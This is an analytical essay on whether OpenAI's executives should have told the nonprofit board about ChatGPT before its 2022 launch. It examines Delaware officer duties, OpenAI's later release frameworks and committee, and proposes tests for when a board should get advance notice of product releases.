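By 30 November 2022, Altman knew that OpenAI was about to release a free public chatbot, and he had argued for releasing it early. He expected language interfaces to be important, and he had reason to know that outside directors were interested in new models, since they were hearing about GPT-4. The Restatement's duty probably covered the launch, because it depends only on whether he had reason to know that the directors would want to hear about it.

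Altman's lawyers would have had reasonable defenses. They could have cited the company's reasons for treating the launch as minor, and no known instruction required him to report releases. If the directors had accepted sparse information for years, he could have inferred that they did not want to hear about minor products. He also did not need to foresee ChatGPT's success, because the law judges an officer by what he knew or should have known at the time.

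Section 8.11 requires a reasonable effort to provide facts but sets no deadline. Directors can question or stop a release only if they know about it beforehand, which is an argument for advance notice. But if the board was not going to decide anything about ChatGPT, Altman's lawyers could argue that a report soon afterwards was enough. Toner's complaint that nobody informed the board in advance could therefore be true without proving a breach.

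Lawyers could also disagree about whom Altman was serving when he backed the launch. He worked mostly for the related companies rather than the nonprofit, and Delaware lets partnerships and limited liability companies narrow their managers' duties by contract. He might say that he acted for those companies, but this argument would probably not have helped him much, because the nonprofit controlled them and he sat on its board. Arguing that the board already knew because three insiders sat on it would have helped him even less, since the insiders could not do the outside directors' oversight for them.

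Liability would be harder to establish. The low forecasts make recklessness hard to prove, and there is no public evidence that Altman kept quiet about ChatGPT to benefit himself. A court would also ask what harm his silence had done. Jackson told the jury that the nonprofit's stake in the business was now worth about $200 billion, much of which is presumably due to ChatGPT. Few people could have sued, because a charity has no stockholders. Usually only the nonprofit itself or a state attorney general could do so.

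Delaware law required at most a reasonable effort to tell the six outside directors about the release. Good practice went further. A careful chief executive would have told all six as soon as OpenAI set a date, and would have mentioned the unfinished security testing so they could ask about it.

The board could act on its dissatisfaction without proving a breach of duty. It could dismiss Altman or instruct him to report future releases, and under the American Law Institute's summary, agents must follow their principal's lawful instructions. Even a complaint of the kind Zilis described would have mattered under section 8.11, because it would have given Altman reason to know what the directors wanted to hear from then on.

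## Whether later release rules would have caught ChatGPT

Probably none of the release rules OpenAI has adopted since 2023 would have required its executives to tell the directors about ChatGPT beforehand. The rules mostly concern models that might help somebody cause a catastrophe, and GPT-3.5 was far from capable of that. The directors might still have heard about the launch under some of the rules, and probably had the best chance under the oldest.

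### What the rules promise the board

OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* on 18 December 2023, a month after the board dismissed Altman. Under the framework, a Preparedness team tested models for catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or kill or severely harm many people. The team scored each model from low to critical in four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the ability to act autonomously. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff then made recommendations to the chief executive or his delegate, who was the "default decision-maker on all decisions". The board could "reverse a decision and/or mandate a revised course of action".

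Under the framework, the Preparedness team would also send the directors a monthly report, and the directors would receive appropriate documents "without needing to proactively ask".

The headline of Voicebot's news report, *OpenAI Grants Board Veto Power* (2023), slightly overstates the board's power. A veto usually stops a decision before it takes effect, whereas the directors could reverse one that the executives had already made. The difference matters for a product launch like ChatGPT's, which drew a million users within five days. To reverse the launch at that point, the board would have had to take the product away from them.

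The board formed its Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024, the day TED released Toner's interview. OpenAI (2024) announced that the committee, whose first members included Altman, would make recommendations to the full board. Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* that Altman left the committee in September, when it gained the power to delay launches. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. D'Angelo, who had been a director when ChatGPT came out, was also a member.

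In its September announcement, *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), OpenAI said that company leadership would brief the committee "on safety evaluations for major model releases". The committee and the full board would oversee launches, with "the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed", and would receive regular reports on current and future models.

A launch can still go ahead without the directors' approval unless they step in. But their power to delay a release implies advance notice, since they can't delay one that has already happened. The announcement does not say how far ahead they must be briefed. It says the committee reviewed the safety assessment of o1, a model OpenAI released that month, but not whether the review came before the release. In February 2025 OpenAI (2025) gave much the same description of the committee's job, as oversight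 of "major model releases".

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), revised that April, promises the board less information than before. The chief executive or his delegate is still responsible for "making deployment go/no-go decisions", and the board may still reverse them. But the revision drops the monthly report to the directors and the promise of documents they don't have to request. Instead, the Safety and Security Committee "will be given visibility into processes" and can require reports from the executives. The regular reports promised in 2024 may well continue, since the revision does not cancel them, but under the framework's text alone, directors now have to know enough to ask for information.

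In October 2025 OpenAI reached an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that allowed it to restructure. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment by campaigners a year later, describes two oversight conditions in the California memorandum. The OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, had to give the committee proper staff and resources and, within a year, appoint another director who did not sit on the board of the business. By the campaigners' count, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards. They think this gives the directors serious conflicts of interest, which is a fair worry about their motives. But sitting on both boards should make them better informed about products, because directors of the business have their own reasons to hear about launches.

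In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, mainly to meet new laws in California and the European Union. It refers readers to the 2025 framework, which "remains the foundation" (OpenAI, 2026), for details of who decides on deployment. The new document requires OpenAI to present material changes to its own text to the committee, so the directors hear about new rules, but it adds no similar requirement for new products.

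In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. No finished version seems to have appeared by December.

### Applying the rules to November 2022

A fair test of the rules has to use only what the team knew in mid-November 2022, before ChatGPT became famous. The team was about to open a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 model to the public, had modest expectations for it, and had not finished security testing.

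Under the 2023 framework, the Preparedness team would first have had to decide whether to test the chatbot. OpenAI promised new tests whenever a model's effective compute (its training computation, adjusted for better methods) more than doubled, or after a "major algorithmic breakthrough". ChatGPT met neither condition, since OpenAI had already used the same training method for InstructGPT. But the framework also called for tests as often as needed to catch any "non-trivial capability change", and a cautious team might have counted a noticeable improvement in conversation as one.

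The tests would almost certainly not have stopped the launch. To score even "medium" for cybersecurity, a model had to do something like halve the time skilled attackers need for key tasks. For weapons, it had to give experts meaningfully better help than they could get elsewhere. GPT-3.5 would probably have scored low on both, and on autonomy. ChatGPT might have scored medium on persuasion, which required only writing about as persuasive as a typical newspaper op-ed. But OpenAI could still release models that scored medium after safeguards.

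The monthly report required by the 2023 rule would have been a weak safeguard, but it gave the directors their best chance of learning about ChatGPT before its release, because it would have gone out whether or not anybody at OpenAI considered ChatGPT important. OpenAI chose the release date about two weeks in advance, so there was roughly an even chance that a report would have gone out between the decision and the launch. That report would have summarised risks and forecasts, not the release schedule, so the directors might have read that the team had tested a chat model without learning that the public would have it by the end of the month. An earlier report could also have mentioned the prototype, which people had been testing for months.

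The September 2024 rule depends instead on the word "major", which the announcement does not define. Executives brief the committee, so they are also the first to decide which releases are major. In 2022, the team did not consider ChatGPT major. Taylor and Summers later defended the launch as a research project built on an existing model, and an executive could have given the same reason for not briefing the committee. Another executive might have decided that any free product for the general public was major, and that would also have been consistent with the rule.

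The 2025 framework is more precise about its scope. It covers a new or updated deployment that has "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold", unless OpenAI has already dealt with the risks in an earlier report on its safeguards. It also gives examples, and three of them might seem to fit ChatGPT:

- *Every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release.* GPT-3.5 was the best model that OpenAI offered to customers, but the company had already trained GPT-4, so it was no longer OpenAI's frontier.
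- *Incremental updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability.* ChatGPT's raw abilities were much the same as those of earlier models. A footnote adds that fine-tuned versions of a model below the "high" threshold ordinarily need no further safety measures.
- *"Any significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model."* Moving from a paid programming interface to a free website was surely a significant change. But the example counts only if the change makes OpenAI's earlier reports on the model "no longer reasonably applicable".

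The third example comes closest to covering ChatGPT, but it probably still would not have. The earlier reports concern severe harm, which the 2025 framework defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, "aren't yet capable enough to pose severe risks" in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. If that was true of models two years newer than GPT-4, it was also true of GPT-3.5, no matter who was using it.

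The Safety Advisory Group settles doubtful cases and could have decided to review ChatGPT anyway. But OpenAI's executives appoint the group's members and can also make decisions without it.

| Rule | Would ChatGPT have reached a threshold that stopped it? | Would the directors have had to hear beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| Framework of December 2023 | Almost certainly not | No, though a monthly report might have mentioned it |
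| Committee's role from September 2024 | The rule sets none | Only if executives considered it a "major" release |
| Framework of April 2025 | No | No, though the committee could have asked |
| Governance framework of May 2026 | Very probably not | No |

### Audience and competitors

These rules are good at catching releases of new, much more capable models like GPT-4. OpenAI would have had to test GPT-4 under either version of the framework, and it would have been hard to deny that its release was major. But the outside directors already knew about GPT-4. The rules would therefore have ensured a briefing on GPT-4, but probably not on ChatGPT, which those directors say they learned about from Twitter.

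So the suspicion that rules about dangerous capabilities miss a launch like ChatGPT's is largely right. But the committee's role, as OpenAI described it in 2024, depends on how important a release is rather than on what the model can do. That only helps if somebody recognises the importance in advance.

The 2025 framework also takes the audience into account, but only when a larger one makes a catastrophe more likely. If GPT-3.5 had been good enough at biology to cross the "high" threshold, OpenAI could have kept the risk down by selling only to developers it knew, since the framework lists restricting access to trusted users as a safeguard. Opening the model to everyone would then have removed that safeguard and required a new review. GPT-3.5 actually needed no such safeguard, so opening it to everyone would not have required a new review for this reason.

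The framework covers competitors in a similarly limited way. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, provided that it says so publicly and stays more protective than the other company. This rule doesn't require OpenAI to consider how rivals will respond to its own releases, including whether a release might push them to hurry. Some of the ChatGPT team were worried about competition before the launch, so a rule that required OpenAI to consider it could have raised that concern in November 2022, without hindsight.

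OpenAI could fairly answer that it never meant the framework to keep directors informed about releases like ChatGPT. It says it deliberately set a high bar for severe harm and that other parts of its safety work cover lesser risks. It removed persuasion from the framework in 2025, arguing that the problem did not fit the definition of severe harm and mostly needed societal solutions. Something similar returned in the 2026 document as "harmful manipulation", but OpenAI calls its approach there exploratory and prefers to monitor manipulation after release. Directors may also hear about product plans at ordinary board meetings, where the framework does not apply. The gap is serious only if OpenAI treats compliance with the framework as proof that the board knows what it needs to know.

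OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that its framework's reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel those under the Responsible Scaling Policy of Anthropic, a rival developer. This similarity in how the two companies write up their evidence does not settle what Anthropic must tell its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a say in who sits on that board. But if Anthropic's directors received only such reports, they could miss a release like ChatGPT in the same way, because capability reports describe what a model can do, and the important fact about ChatGPT was who could use it.

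### The committee and the 2026 releases

The framework was written for models like GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model was the company's first to reach the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, because with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began rolling it out two days later.

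Under the 2024 commitment, executives should have briefed the committee before that rollout. They very likely did, given how much else was going on. But there seems to be no public account of when the committee heard the results of the safety tests, what it was told, or whether it considered a delay.

The directors cannot have first learned of Astra on launch day. OpenAI said publicly on 7 August that it was pausing internal work on the model until it could meet stricter security controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Anyone who read the news had more than three weeks' notice that an unusually dangerous model was coming. That is much more notice than Toner says she had in 2022, but a press report is no substitute for a briefing in which a director can ask about the tests.

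Later in September OpenAI decided not to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the explanation that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI's head of safety systems gave the reasons, and the report mentions no role for the board or the committee. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI can hold back a model it had planned to sell, but not that the committee used its power to delay, because the executives could have made the same decision on their own.

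OpenAI's most recent description of the process, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), is also vague. It states that OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and "overseen" by the committee. This wording does not commit the company to a review, and a committee can oversee a decision by reading about it afterwards.

The committee gained a member with relevant expertise that autumn, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. He joined the nonprofit board on 9 September, which met the condition in the California memorandum about six weeks before the deadline. The Astra rollout had already begun, so he could not have reviewed it beforehand as a member. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.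 He also thought that outsiders should judge AI developers by behaviour they can verify. By that standard, the committee's part in the two Astra decisions is hard to judge.

The committee can also learn from employees what executives leave out. In 2022 the nonprofit had no written whistleblower policy. Under the 2025 framework, staff can ask for a summary of a model's test results and report possible violations. But in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (October 2026), Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, told the committee, among others, that the handling of their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They were giving their side of a dispute and not writing about a particular release. If they are right that staff are afraid, the committee now depends on the executives' briefings more than the written rules suggest.

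## Which product decisions a nonprofit board should hear about first

A nonprofit board should get advance notice of any release that lets a new group of people use the organisation's technology, even if few are expected to use it. By that standard, OpenAI's executives should have told the outside directors about ChatGPT before its release, though they did not need the directors' consent. OpenAI's later release rules would probably not have required that notice.

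No regulator or court has adopted the tests proposed below. They combine ordinary governance practice with economic research on why boards end up poorly informed, and reasonable people could choose different tests. Each test depends on what executives can know before a launch, so a product's later success doesn't affect whether the board should have been told first.

### What governance guidance covers

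Many boards keep a schedule of reserved matters, a list of decisions that only the full board may take. The Chartered Governance Institute, a professional body for company secretaries, describes the usual division in *Matters reserved for the board*. An effective board controls the business but delegates day-to-day responsibility to executives. The institute has a separate note, *Matters reserved for the board of trustees*, for charities that delegate significant functions to a senior management team.

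Wikimedia UK, a charity that supports Wikipedia and related projects, has adapted such guidance. Its *Matters reserved for the Board* has one column for the board and another for the chief executive. The board is ultimately responsible for the mission, and the chief executive answers to the board for daily management. Under a list like that, opening a new website would normally be the chief executive's decision.

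Some companies also reserve decisions for the board based on their likely effects. GBG's *Schedule of Matters Reserved for the Board* (2024), from a British identity-verification company, requires the board's approval for initiatives likely to have a material regulatory or competitive impact. That could cover a product too cheap to exceed any spending limit. But applying this rule requires a forecast, and OpenAI's staff got theirs for ChatGPT badly wrong.

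A schedule of this kind settles who decides. It is less useful for decisions that executives may make alone but should tell the board about first. The *Corporate Governance Code Guidance* (2024), from the regulator that oversees Britain's code, the Financial Reporting Council, comes closer to covering these. It suggests that boards ask whether executives explain issues early enough for directors to raise concerns "well before the point of decision". It also says the chief executive should ensure that directors get accurate, timely and clear information, and should give them a balanced account of any disagreement among senior managers before a final decision. For ChatGPT, that would have meant telling the board that some people wanted to wait for GPT-4.

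The FRC wrote this guidance for companies listed in London, and even they don't have to follow it, so it can't show that Altman broke a rule. It is still a useful description of what a well-run board expects to hear.

### Why a chief executive may tell a strict board less

Guidance of this kind assumes that a chief executive wants to keep the board informed. Adams and Ferreira (2007), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, used an economic model to explain why he might not. Their argument goes as follows:

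1. The chief executive has information that the directors lack, and he can choose whether to share it.
2. The directors both advise him and monitor him. If he shares what he knows, he gets better advice.
3. Better-informed directors also monitor him more intensively, so they are more likely to interfere with something he wants to do.
4. Independent directors are tougher monitors. He therefore risks more by informing them, and may prefer to do without their advice.

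In a simplified version with invented numbers, suppose good advice is worth 10 to the chief executive and he would lose 100 if the board vetoed his project. If telling a friendly board raises the chance of a veto by 5 percentage points, his expected loss is 5, so he speaks up. If telling a strict board raises it by 20 points, his expected loss is 20, so he keeps quiet. He shares the information when *A* > *p* × *L*, where *A* is the value of the advice, *p* is the added chance of a veto and *L* is what he would lose from a veto.

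Adams and Ferreira conclude that a board friendly to management can sometimes be the best choice, because managers will tell it more. That is awkward for a charity like OpenAI, whose directors were there to put the mission before the business. Directors friendly enough to be told everything might be reluctant to act on what they learn.

But a board can also give the chief executive more to lose by staying silent. Suppose the strict board has told him to report certain releases, and he would lose trust worth 15 to him if it caught him breaking the rule. Speaking up now gains him 10 in advice and saves him 15 in trust, which together outweigh the expected loss of 20. Such a rule should work especially well for public launches, which the directors are certain to find out about, and less well for private tests, which they might never hear about.

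Under the model, Altman may have had a motive to keep quiet about ChatGPT, since six of the nine directors were outsiders, but that is not evidence that he acted on it. If he thought the launch was trivial, he would have expected no useful advice and little interference from the board. A reporting rule would help whether he forgot or kept quiet on purpose.

### Six tests to apply before a release

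A rule needs to specify what the chief executive must report. These questions would cover most of what a nonprofit AI developer's directors would want to know.

- *New capability.* Can the product do something important that none of the organisation's earlier releases could? A slightly better benchmark score doesn't count.
- *New audience or form of access.* Can a group of people use the technology directly for the first time, for example because it no longer requires payment, programming or an invitation? A small discount or a translated menu doesn't count.
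- *Difficulty of reversal.* If the release went badly, would the organisation struggle to withdraw it within a day or so? If it had published the model itself for anyone to download, it could never get all the copies back.
- *Effect on rivals.* Are executives choosing the date to beat a competitor, or do they expect competitors to hurry in response?
- *Unresolved safety objections.* Has anyone responsible for safety objected without getting an answer, or is a required test unfinished?
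- *Large commitments.* Would the decision commit more money than a limit set by the board, or stake the organisation's reputation on a promise it would struggle to withdraw?

Few product decisions should need the board's approval. The board should have to approve large commitments and any release that both has a new capability and is hard to reverse, because directors could not easily correct a mistake afterwards. It should get advance notice of any other decision that meets at least one of the tests. The rest can go on a list that directors receive every quarter.

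OpenAI's board already voted on large commitments. Techzine's *Musk wanted Tesla to acquire OpenAI* reports that Zilis objected to a proposed deal with the fusion company Helion because Helion's technology was unproven and it had no working product. Such objections are most useful before a deal is signed.

### Four decisions compared

The table applies the tests to two actual releases and two typical decisions. The ChatGPT column uses only what OpenAI's staff knew on 29 November 2022, the day before the launch.

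| Test | Routine API model update | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Partner's limited test of an unreleased model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New capability | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| New audience or form of access | No | Yes | Partly | Yes, but a small one |
| Hard to reverse | No | No | Yes, once customers relied on it | No |
| Effect on rivals | No | Probably | Yes | Probably not |
| Unresolved safety objection | No | Unclear | Possibly | Yes, if a required review is unfinished |
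| Large commitment | No | No | Probably | No |
| What the board should get | Later report | Advance notice | A vote on approval | Advance notice |

ChatGPT meets the audience test regardless of how many users OpenAI expected. The highest guess in the staff betting pool was 100,000 users in the first week. Even if that guess had been right, the website would have let the general public use these models directly for the first time. OpenAI's executives knew this as soon as they decided on a public website.

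With ChatGPT, OpenAI dealt with the public directly and let people ask about anything. Some people had already used GPT-3.5 through developers' products, which makes the change smaller, but those developers had chosen what the model was for and stood between OpenAI and the user. The change would be a poor reason to require a board vote on the launch, but it is enough to justify sending the directors a paragraph.

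ChatGPT probably also meets the test about rivals. According to The Atlantic's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, Altman pushed for the launch to beat competitors and to see how people used the product. The article also credits ChatGPT with prompting Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, but that doesn't count here because nobody could have been sure of it on 29 November.

The safety test is harder to apply. The Atlantic mentions staff concerns about whether ChatGPT was ready, which might mean that people thought it was unsafe or only embarrassing. Security testing was unfinished when the team set the release date, which would have met the safety test then, but perhaps not two weeks later, after the red-teaming.

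The developer model text-davinci-003 could have gone on the quarterly list, because it went to the same customers as before through the same interface.

For GPT-4, the tests require more than OpenAI's present rules, which let executives go ahead without the Safety and Security Committee's consent. Requiring consent would put a heavy burden on part-time directors, who would need enough technical advice to avoid approving everything or refusing whatever they didn't understand. A board without that advice might reasonably settle for early notice and the power to delay.

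A partner can also act before the developer knows about it, as may have happened when Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India. Executives can't give the board advance notice in that case, but they should tell the board as soon as they find out.

### Overload, delay and interference

The simplest objection is that directors will get too much to read. This objection is serious because executives have a reason to send too much. Once they know they might be fired for an omission, they will report every doubtful case, and the one important launch of the year may be item 14 in a long email. If that launch goes wrong, the executives can say that the board knew, and the directors would share the blame despite being no better informed than before.

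A notice should therefore be short and state which test the release meets. The FRC recommends that board papers include a summary and make clear what directors need to do about the matter. For ChatGPT, an imaginary notice in mid-November 2022 might have read:

> On 30 November we plan to open a free public website where people can chat with a GPT-3.5 model. Until now only developers and invited testers could use these models directly. We expect fewer than 100,000 users in the first week. The model still makes things up, and we have not finished security testing. Some of the team would rather wait for GPT-4. We can take the site down if necessary. You don't need to approve this, but please call me by the 23rd if you have concerns.

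Anyone who knew the project could write such a notice in ten minutes. At three hours a week, each outside director had about 156 hours a year for the nonprofit. If 12 releases a year met a test for notifying the board, and a director spent five minutes on each notice, reading the notices would take one hour a year. If 200 releases a year met a test, reading the notices would take about 17 hours, and the board should tighten the tests.

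A better objection is that notifying the board could delay launches. If even one director replies with worries, the chief executive may feel he has to postpone the launch while he tries to persuade her, and the board's right to be informed could gradually become a veto. In a fast-moving business, staff may also stop suggesting small public experiments if each one has to wait for six busy directors.

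The rule can limit this by setting a short notice period, perhaps a week, after which the launch goes ahead unless a majority of the board votes to stop it. ChatGPT's team had two weeks, so a week's notice need not have delayed the launch. Urgent security fixes should be exempt. No rule can remove all the informal pressure, and a board probably shouldn't try to remove it if it wants its questions to influence decisions.

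Directors who hear about products may also start trying to manage them, for example by asking for a different name or a stricter filter. Staff may then design the product to please a part-time board, and the directors would later have to judge the chief executive for a launch they helped to shape. In Adams and Ferreira's model, advice from directors is a benefit, but here giving it could make them worse monitors.

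The notice to OpenAI's board would have been a request for concerns, not for a decision. A director should be able to ask about tests, risks and the reasons for the timing, and to call a meeting if she is still unhappy. She should leave the product's name and design to the staff. Some directors will ignore this distinction, and the chair will have to enforce it.

It is hard to say whether advance notice would have changed anything in 2022. The directors might have asked about the security testing or what competitors would do. They would probably have let OpenAI go ahead, since the company described the product as an experiment and could withdraw it. Even so, they would already have known about the launch when people began asking them about it.

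### Directors with rival interests

A chief executive might also worry that a director will tell a competitor. OpenAI had good reason to consider this in November 2022, because three of its six outside directors had their own businesses in the same field or were close to someone who might start one.

*How a mother of Elon Musk's children became a key witness* (Gold, 2026) reports evidence that Zilis was a go-between for Musk and OpenAI's leaders until Musk started his own AI company in 2023. In 2018, after Musk had left the board, she texted him to ask whether she should stay "close and friendly" with OpenAI "to keep info flowing". He wanted her to, and said he planned to try to recruit several OpenAI staff to Tesla.

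That exchange was two years before Zilis became a director, and it doesn't show that she gave Musk a launch plan. She testified that her relationship with him had not affected her conduct on the board. She resigned in 2023, explaining to a friend that there was nothing to be done "when the father of your babies starts a competitive effort". Still, a chief executive who knew about the text would have had reason to worry.

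Reid Hoffman's conflict was more direct. In 2022, while he was an OpenAI director, he co-founded Inflection AI, which went on to make a personal assistant called Pi and language models that competed with OpenAI's. So when ChatGPT came out, a director entitled to hear about it was helping to build a possible competitor. *AI is exposing awkward ties on Meta and Microsoft boards* (Meyer, 2023) reports that Hoffman left OpenAI's board in March 2023 because he wanted to invest in companies that used its technology. He also mentioned Inflection when he announced the move.

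Adam D'Angelo's company, Quora, developed Poe, an app that offers chatbots from several developers. Semafor reported that he hoped it would become a kind of web browser for AI, with services from both OpenAI and Anthropic. That made Quora a customer of OpenAI and a possible competitor for the same users. If he was already planning Poe in November 2022, he would have found it useful to know that OpenAI was about to offer a free chatbot.

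D'Angelo seems to have handled the conflict openly. After returning as chief executive, Altman (2023) wrote on X that D'Angelo had always been clear about it, had recused himself when appropriate and had offered to leave if the board thought it necessary. He added that OpenAI had found it helpful to have a customer on the board. Altman had reason to be polite, because he had just accepted a new board that included D'Angelo, but he was also defending a director who had voted to fire him less than two weeks earlier.

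Douglas Chia, a governance scholar at Rutgers Law School, told Meyer that a director with such a conflict usually discloses it and the board decides what to do. Often the board lets him stay on, provided he leaves the room and doesn't vote when the conflict matters. For a product launch, the board could go further and send the notice only to directors without a conflict. In November 2022 that might have meant Toner, McCauley and Hurd, none of whom is known to have had a competing AI business. The risk of a leak could therefore justify telling the other three less, but it doesn't explain well why all six would be told nothing.

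Secrecy was a fairly weak reason not to tell the board about ChatGPT, since outsiders, including two company founders, had already tried the prototype. A competitor couldn't have done much with a paragraph about a chatbot two weeks before its release. Details of an unreleased model like GPT-4 would have been more useful, so the case for restricted briefings is stronger there.

Nell Minow, a corporate governance adviser, told Meyer that AI affects "every aspect of operations and strategy", so she doubts that recusal from particular briefings or votes can solve this kind of problem. She was talking about the boards of large technology companies, but her argument applies more strongly to a company that only makes AI. If OpenAI had kept half its outside directors away from every sensitive release, the other half would have had to do nearly all the oversight.

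The opposite view is that directors with outside interests are often the ones who know the industry. David Berger, a Silicon Valley lawyer, told Meyer that companies often invite such directors to join partly for this knowledge. In 2022 Hoffman and D'Angelo may have been the directors best able to judge what a free chatbot would do to the market. Restricting their briefings would have protected OpenAI's plans, but OpenAI would have lost their advice.

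Minow's argument is stronger when a director's conflict recurs. A board can make one decision without him, but it should replace him if it can't trust him with a brief notice about any new product.

The board would also need to decide, before any particular launch, which directors have conflicts of interest. If the chief executive decided, he could brief his friends and leave out his critics. Directors without competing interests could instead keep the list of those with conflicts, and tell the people on it whenever a restricted notice had gone out, without revealing its contents. This could still fail if a director hid the interest that would have put her on the list. According to Gold, Brockman testified that the board let Zilis stay because she had described her relationship with Musk as platonic, and that he learned otherwise only later.

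The company secretary, whom the FRC makes responsible for good information flows to the board, is the obvious person to send the notice instead of the chief executive. The secretary could work from the release calendar, so the board would still hear about a launch that the chief executive forgot or preferred not to mention. In 2022, however, OpenAI's secretary spent most of his time working for the companies the board was supposed to oversee, and he would have had to report on his own colleagues. The notice also needs to be accurate, and even an independent secretary could check a date more easily than a statement that the lawyers had cleared a model. Murati testified that Altman had once wrongly told her that the lawyers had cleared one.
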